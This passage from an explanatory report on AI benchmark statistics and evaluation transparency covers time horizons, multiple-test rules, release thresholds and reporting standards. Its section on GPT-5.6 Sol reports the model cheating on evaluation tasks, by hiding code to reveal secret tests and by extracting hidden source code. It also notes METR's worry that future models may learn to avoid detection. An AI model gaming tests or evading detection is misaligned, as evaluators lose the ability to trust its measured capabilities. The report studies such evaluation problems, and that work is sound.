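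The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary freely with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

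For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a developer had set a limit of 40 hours, this result could not have ruled out that the model was over it. If the limit were eight hours, the whole interval would be above it, but the lower end would be above it by only half an hour. A 10% reduction would move that end below the limit, and the interval accounts for the choice of tasks and the luck of each attempt but not for most of the choices in the table.

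### Three horizons for one model

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how to score cheating. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

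| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

Each method has a flaw. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure can make it look less capable than it is. Scoring it as a success credits the model for finding a loophole in the test, which is a worrying skill but not the one the task was meant to measure. Excluding these runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the two higher estimates are extrapolations. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

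METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on expert judgement about several kinds of evidence, and the time horizon alone would not support it.

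Such decisions won't necessarily become easier as models behave better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because more serious problems would probably have been visible too. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A low misbehaviour rate on a test is therefore better evidence if the evaluator has also checked whether the model recognizes the test.

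### Combining several tests

Developers usually run many tests, and they need a rule for combining the results. A cautious rule is to act on any single alarm. If a safe model has a 5% chance of setting off each of ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The chance is lower if the tests tend to trigger together, but results from different safety benchmarks often agree so little that the reduction may be small.

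Dividing the 5% by ten, as in Bonferroni's correction, brings the chance of any false alarm back under 5%, but it also makes the tests miss more real dangers. Suppose one test measures a danger whose true size is 2.5 standard errors above the limit. The test would detect it 80% of the time at the 5% level, but only 47% of the time at the 0.5% level.

A second round of testing does better. The developer keeps the 5% level, pauses after an alarm, and repeats the test on new items with four times as many trials. A safe model would fail both tests in only about 2.5% of cases. The larger second test would almost never miss a dangerous model, so the overall detection rate would stay near 80%.

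If the developer has to rule out every danger, all ten upper bounds must be below their limits, and no correction for multiple testing is necessary. A model that truly exceeds one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all ten. But requiring a model to pass every test also makes safe models more likely to fail. A safe model with a 90% chance of passing each independent test would pass all ten only 35% of the time.

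Averaging the tests avoids these problems but can hide a severe result. A model that never succeeds on nine dangerous tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the tenth averages 6%, which is below a limit of 10%. If the tenth task is a step towards a biological weapon, the zeros on the other nine do not offset that risk. Averages make sense only for tests that measure the same danger.

### How developers use the evidence

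Developers sort models into levels and attach safeguards to each level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as "High" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and says that none reaches "High" in self-improvement. The models differ in capability but share these levels, so a buyer can't infer from Terra's lower rank that it is in a lower risk category.

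Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards, which a developer can make before proving that the model has crossed the threshold. This is sensible when a test is inconclusive and missing a danger would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. Claiming that a model is below the threshold requires stronger evidence, because it removes a reason for caution.

Self-improvement is especially hard to judge from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents succeed at the company's real research tasks. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents thus still failed more than half the time on these tasks, whereas METR estimated that Opus 4.6, a model from February, could complete 12-hour benchmark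 tasks half the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and it says employees who know the background would be faster. Its tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam's argument is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a measure of automated research. But low success on long tasks doesn't show that AI has little effect on the pace of research, because agents that handle many short tasks could speed it up considerably.

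METR investigated that effect directly at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and from Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If a threshold were set at exactly twice the earlier rate, the interval wouldn't settle whether it had been crossed, so her conclusion also depends on how one reads the policy and the rest of the evidence. Outsiders can't fully check it, because the public version of the report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk.

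Benchmarks may settle fewer of these decisions in future. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. When a model solves nearly every task in a suite, the test can still show that it has passed a low threshold, but it can't put an upper bound on what the model can do.

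## Publishing a comparison that others can recompute

Even when none of the evidence is confidential, outsiders often can't check a benchmark comparison, because the evaluator published the scores but not the results and rules behind them. This matters most when a company or a regulator uses a combined score to decide whether to release a model.

### A release decision that an outsider can test

Suppose a developer tests a model for three kinds of misuse and will release it only if the weighted average of the three success rates is below 20%.

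| Test | Success rate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 12% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Biological weapons | 30% | 40% | 12.0 |
| Fraud | 14% | 20% | 2.8 |
| Combined | – | 100% | 19.6 |

The model passes with a score of 19.6%. Readers can't examine that decision from the score alone, but with the whole table they can see how close it was. Moving three percentage points of weight from cyberattacks to biological weapons is enough to block the release, because each point moved adds 0.18 points to the total. With item-level results, readers can also calculate the uncertainty. If each success rate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the combined score has a 95% interval of 17.2 to 22.0, which includes the limit. Readers might also object to averaging such different dangers at all.

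A determined critic can nearly always find some assumption that reverses a close decision, so a reversal proves little by itself. It matters more when the new assumption is about as reasonable as the old one. A three-point change in weight surely meets that standard. Publishing the rule before running the tests helps the developer guard against unfair criticism and its own temptation to adjust the weights.

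### How a missing exclusion rule changes a rank

Two more invented models, Alder and Hawthorn, take a benchmark of 500 items. Alder gets 400 right, but its provider returns no answer on 20 items. Hawthorn gets 408 right and has two missing answers. The evaluator doesn't report how it treated the missing answers.

| Treatment of missing answers | Alder | Hawthorn | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 400 of 500 (80.0%) | 408 of 500 (81.6%) | Hawthorn |
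| Leave them out for that model only | 400 of 480 (83.3%) | 408 of 498 (81.9%) | Alder |
| Leave those items out for both models | 398 of 478 (83.3%) | 400 of 478 (83.7%) | Hawthorn |

The second method favours Alder because the 20 items Alder did not answer were hard enough that Hawthorn got only eight of them right. The third method removes that advantage but does not account for the times a customer of Alder's provider would get no answer. An evaluator who wanted Alder to win could pick the second method after seeing the results, and nobody could tell from the published scores.

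Exclusions can matter far more than this. Leaving out the runs that involved cheating raised METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon about sixfold. Readers know this only because METR published both figures.

### What the record should contain

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators record access dates, random seeds, the exact wording of system prompts and the version of any LLM judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds the provider, the code version and a label showing each run's purpose. The table combines their advice with the requirements from earlier sections.

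| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and access dates; for open-weight models, a checksum of the files |
| Configuration | Full prompts, temperature, token limit, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, safeguards on or off |
| Items | Version of the benchmark, and a list of excluded items with reasons |
| Runs | Number per item, with debugging and tuning runs kept apart from final ones |
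| LLM judge | Version, prompt, grading criteria and the judge's own replies |
| Item-level results | One row for each model, item and run, with the reply if it is safe to publish |
| Code | The exact version that scored the replies and combined the scores |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, and what counted as one observation |
| Rules | Dated rules for scoring, exclusions, weights and the final decision |

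(A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches.)

Most of this takes little space. Running ten models five times on each of 1,000 items produces 50,000 rows of grades, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

Ganhotra also argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include what reviewers found wrong with the benchmark, any requirements that the tests check but the tasks don't mention, and a second score on the cleaner items. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private coding test and its predecessor scored 68.5%, but disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how anyone checked it.

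### Leaks, hazards, costs and models that disappear

The most common objection to full publication is that published items end up in training data. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two public coding benchmarks, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the items most and least similar to their training data. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easy, but there is still a real risk that publishing items will contaminate training data.

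An evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret can still publish the result for each one, identified only by a number. Outsiders can then recompute the scores, paired comparisons, intervals and ranks. They can't check whether a question is fair or its answer key is right, so someone independent needs access to the questions. OpenAI used checks like these to find that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken. The evaluator can also publish a checksum of the secret question file so that a later reviewer can confirm that the questions haven't changed.

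NIST started a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can voluntarily submit models, and NIST tests them on data that the developers can't see. The programme is starting with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warns that results on the few early datasets may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing a result isn't an endorsement. Test data is harder to keep hidden when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. The evaluator then needs an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions.

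Tests of dangerous knowledge are harder to publish in full, because a model's replies may be as hazardous as the questions. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI developed it in partnership with NIST's AI centre and has run about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's head of policy says the data is held out so that models can't learn the test. For such tests, the evaluator can publish the scoring code and the grades, and a government body can rerun the rest. The public must then trust that body, but this is better than relying only on a developer that wants to release its model.

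The cost of rerunning everything is a good reason not to demand it of outsiders, but a weak reason to withhold the record, since recalculating a score from 50,000 stored grades costs almost nothing. A partial rerun can also be useful. Suppose a developer reports 84% on 1,000 items and the model's true success rate is 74%. An independent rerun of 100 random items would find a statistically significant discrepancy about 70% of the time, though it would rarely detect an exaggeration of two points.

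When a provider withdraws a hosted model, researchers can no longer rerun it, and its archived replies are the only evidence left. They can regrade those replies with a better parser, as Hugging Face did, or with a different judge, but they can't learn how the model would have answered a different prompt. Researchers can still rerun an open-weight model as long as someone keeps the files.

### NIST's drafts and the Princeton criticism

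NIST published the draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It is aimed at the technical staff of organizations that develop, deploy or test AI, and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. In July, the international network's guidance still cited the January draft. A final version might carry a different number, since NIST has given the number SP 2400-801 to a newer draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (Uplift is the extra help that a person gets from AI, and comments on that draft are open until February 22.)

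Evaluators could follow the January draft of NIST AI 800-2 and still publish no item-level results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that they "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The comment, by a group of researchers, supports the draft's structure but criticizes its focus on accuracy.

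The researchers want NIST to make reliability a goal in its own right, with four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers use five runs per task and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

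Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, and the other has a 70% chance on every task. Over five runs, the first agent completes 70% of tasks every time, while the second does so on only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but it can't do this with the second, which might fail on any task. Their average scores are the same, so readers can see the difference only if the evaluator publishes each run's result on each task.

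This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that new items usually improve a score's precision more than repeated runs do, because the Princeton University researchers want to measure consistency, which requires repeated runs. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, comes from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. They also argue that properly checking an agent's safety requires transcripts, because an agent can reach the right result by breaking rules.

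A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), presents a four-stage method that organizations can use to design their own assessments of AI systems, including systems that aren't language models. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) NIST released it in August and took comments until October 6. The firm that wanted to sort its emails could use the framework to plan a test, but it isn't a standard for publishing comparisons between models.

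### The international guidance and the EU code

The international network's members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it changed its focus to measurement. The UK's AI Security Institute announced the network's first best-practice document on July 23, 2026, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

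The document is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It doesn't cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for combining scores or comparing them with a safety threshold. Many of the tests in the last two sections are therefore outside its scope.

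The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's and the judge's replies. Even unpublished logs make a later audit possible. The network also recommends using separate items for tuning the prompt and for the final score, with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test as a starting point. If a 500-item benchmark reserved a quarter of its items (125) for the final test, a score of 84% would have an interval of about 6.4 points either side, compared with 3.2 if all 500 were used. The network calls these shares a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items is what matters. An evaluator who wants to rank similar models should reserve many more for the final test.

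The closest thing to a legal requirement is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As the network notes, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the results aren't due to a fault in the test), external validity (they hold under real conditions) and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which legally requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them. However, a developer could demonstrate reproducibility to a regulator without publishing any item-level results.

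### How much evaluators publish now

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues collected reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The abstract counts 101,843 results and the main text 101,955, which illustrates why a record needs a version and a date. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature from 93.9%. The median benchmark had documentation for only three of the 28 fields they looked for (10.7%).

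Developers documented their tests less thoroughly than outside evaluators did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs where both had reported results, outside evaluators disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers disclosed none.

Few results have been independently checked, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where different organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of the differences on small benchmarks may be due to chance.

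Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. The data come from scraped leaderboards, community contributions and automatic conversion of harness output, so a setting that a developer reported only in a technical report could count as missing. One field was empty for every benchmark, partly because it relies on developers volunteering the information. But a reader who has to search several documents for the temperature setting is still likely to give up.

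Reuel and colleagues drew their results from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public store for evaluation data. It accepts item-level results and can convert output from common harnesses, including lm-eval. An evaluator who already uses one of these harnesses could publish much of the record with little extra work.

### Recomputing a number and measuring the right thing

A complete record lets readers catch arithmetic mistakes. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of harm by that category's share of real requests. They illustrate this with published refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and request rates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table repeats their calculation.

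| Category | Harmful requests not refused | Share of real requests | Published result per 100,000 requests | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The last two published results don't follow from the inputs, and recomputing them changes which category comes first. The general point still holds, since exposure differs widely even where refusal rates are similar. Readers can find and correct the error because the paper gives the inputs and the formula.

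But recomputing can't show whether the corrected numbers measure danger. An answer that the model didn't refuse may be harmless, and one answer that helps an extremist plan an attack may be worse than thousands of sexual ones. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore severity. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Most (68%) tested single exchanges, although harm can build up over a long conversation.

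Their own demonstration shows that the order of two models can depend on whether harm is totalled or measured per interaction. They tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers who describe mental-health problems. For conversations about suicide attempts, they estimate that the potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol is about 14 times that from claude-sonnet-5. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimate is higher for gpt-5.6-sol because ChatGPT has a 59% share of use in their model and Claude has 3%. Dividing each model's estimated harm by its listed number of interactions gives 0.34 for gpt-5.6-sol and 0.52 for claude-sonnet-5, which reverses the order. A health agency deciding which company to contact first can use the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per interaction.

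*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) makes eight recommendations for benchmarks, only one of which is about statistical comparisons between models. The others include defining what the benchmark should measure, choosing representative tasks, analysing errors and justifying the claim that the score measures what it should. For a safety benchmark, part of that justification could come from checking whether models with worse scores cause more harm in use.
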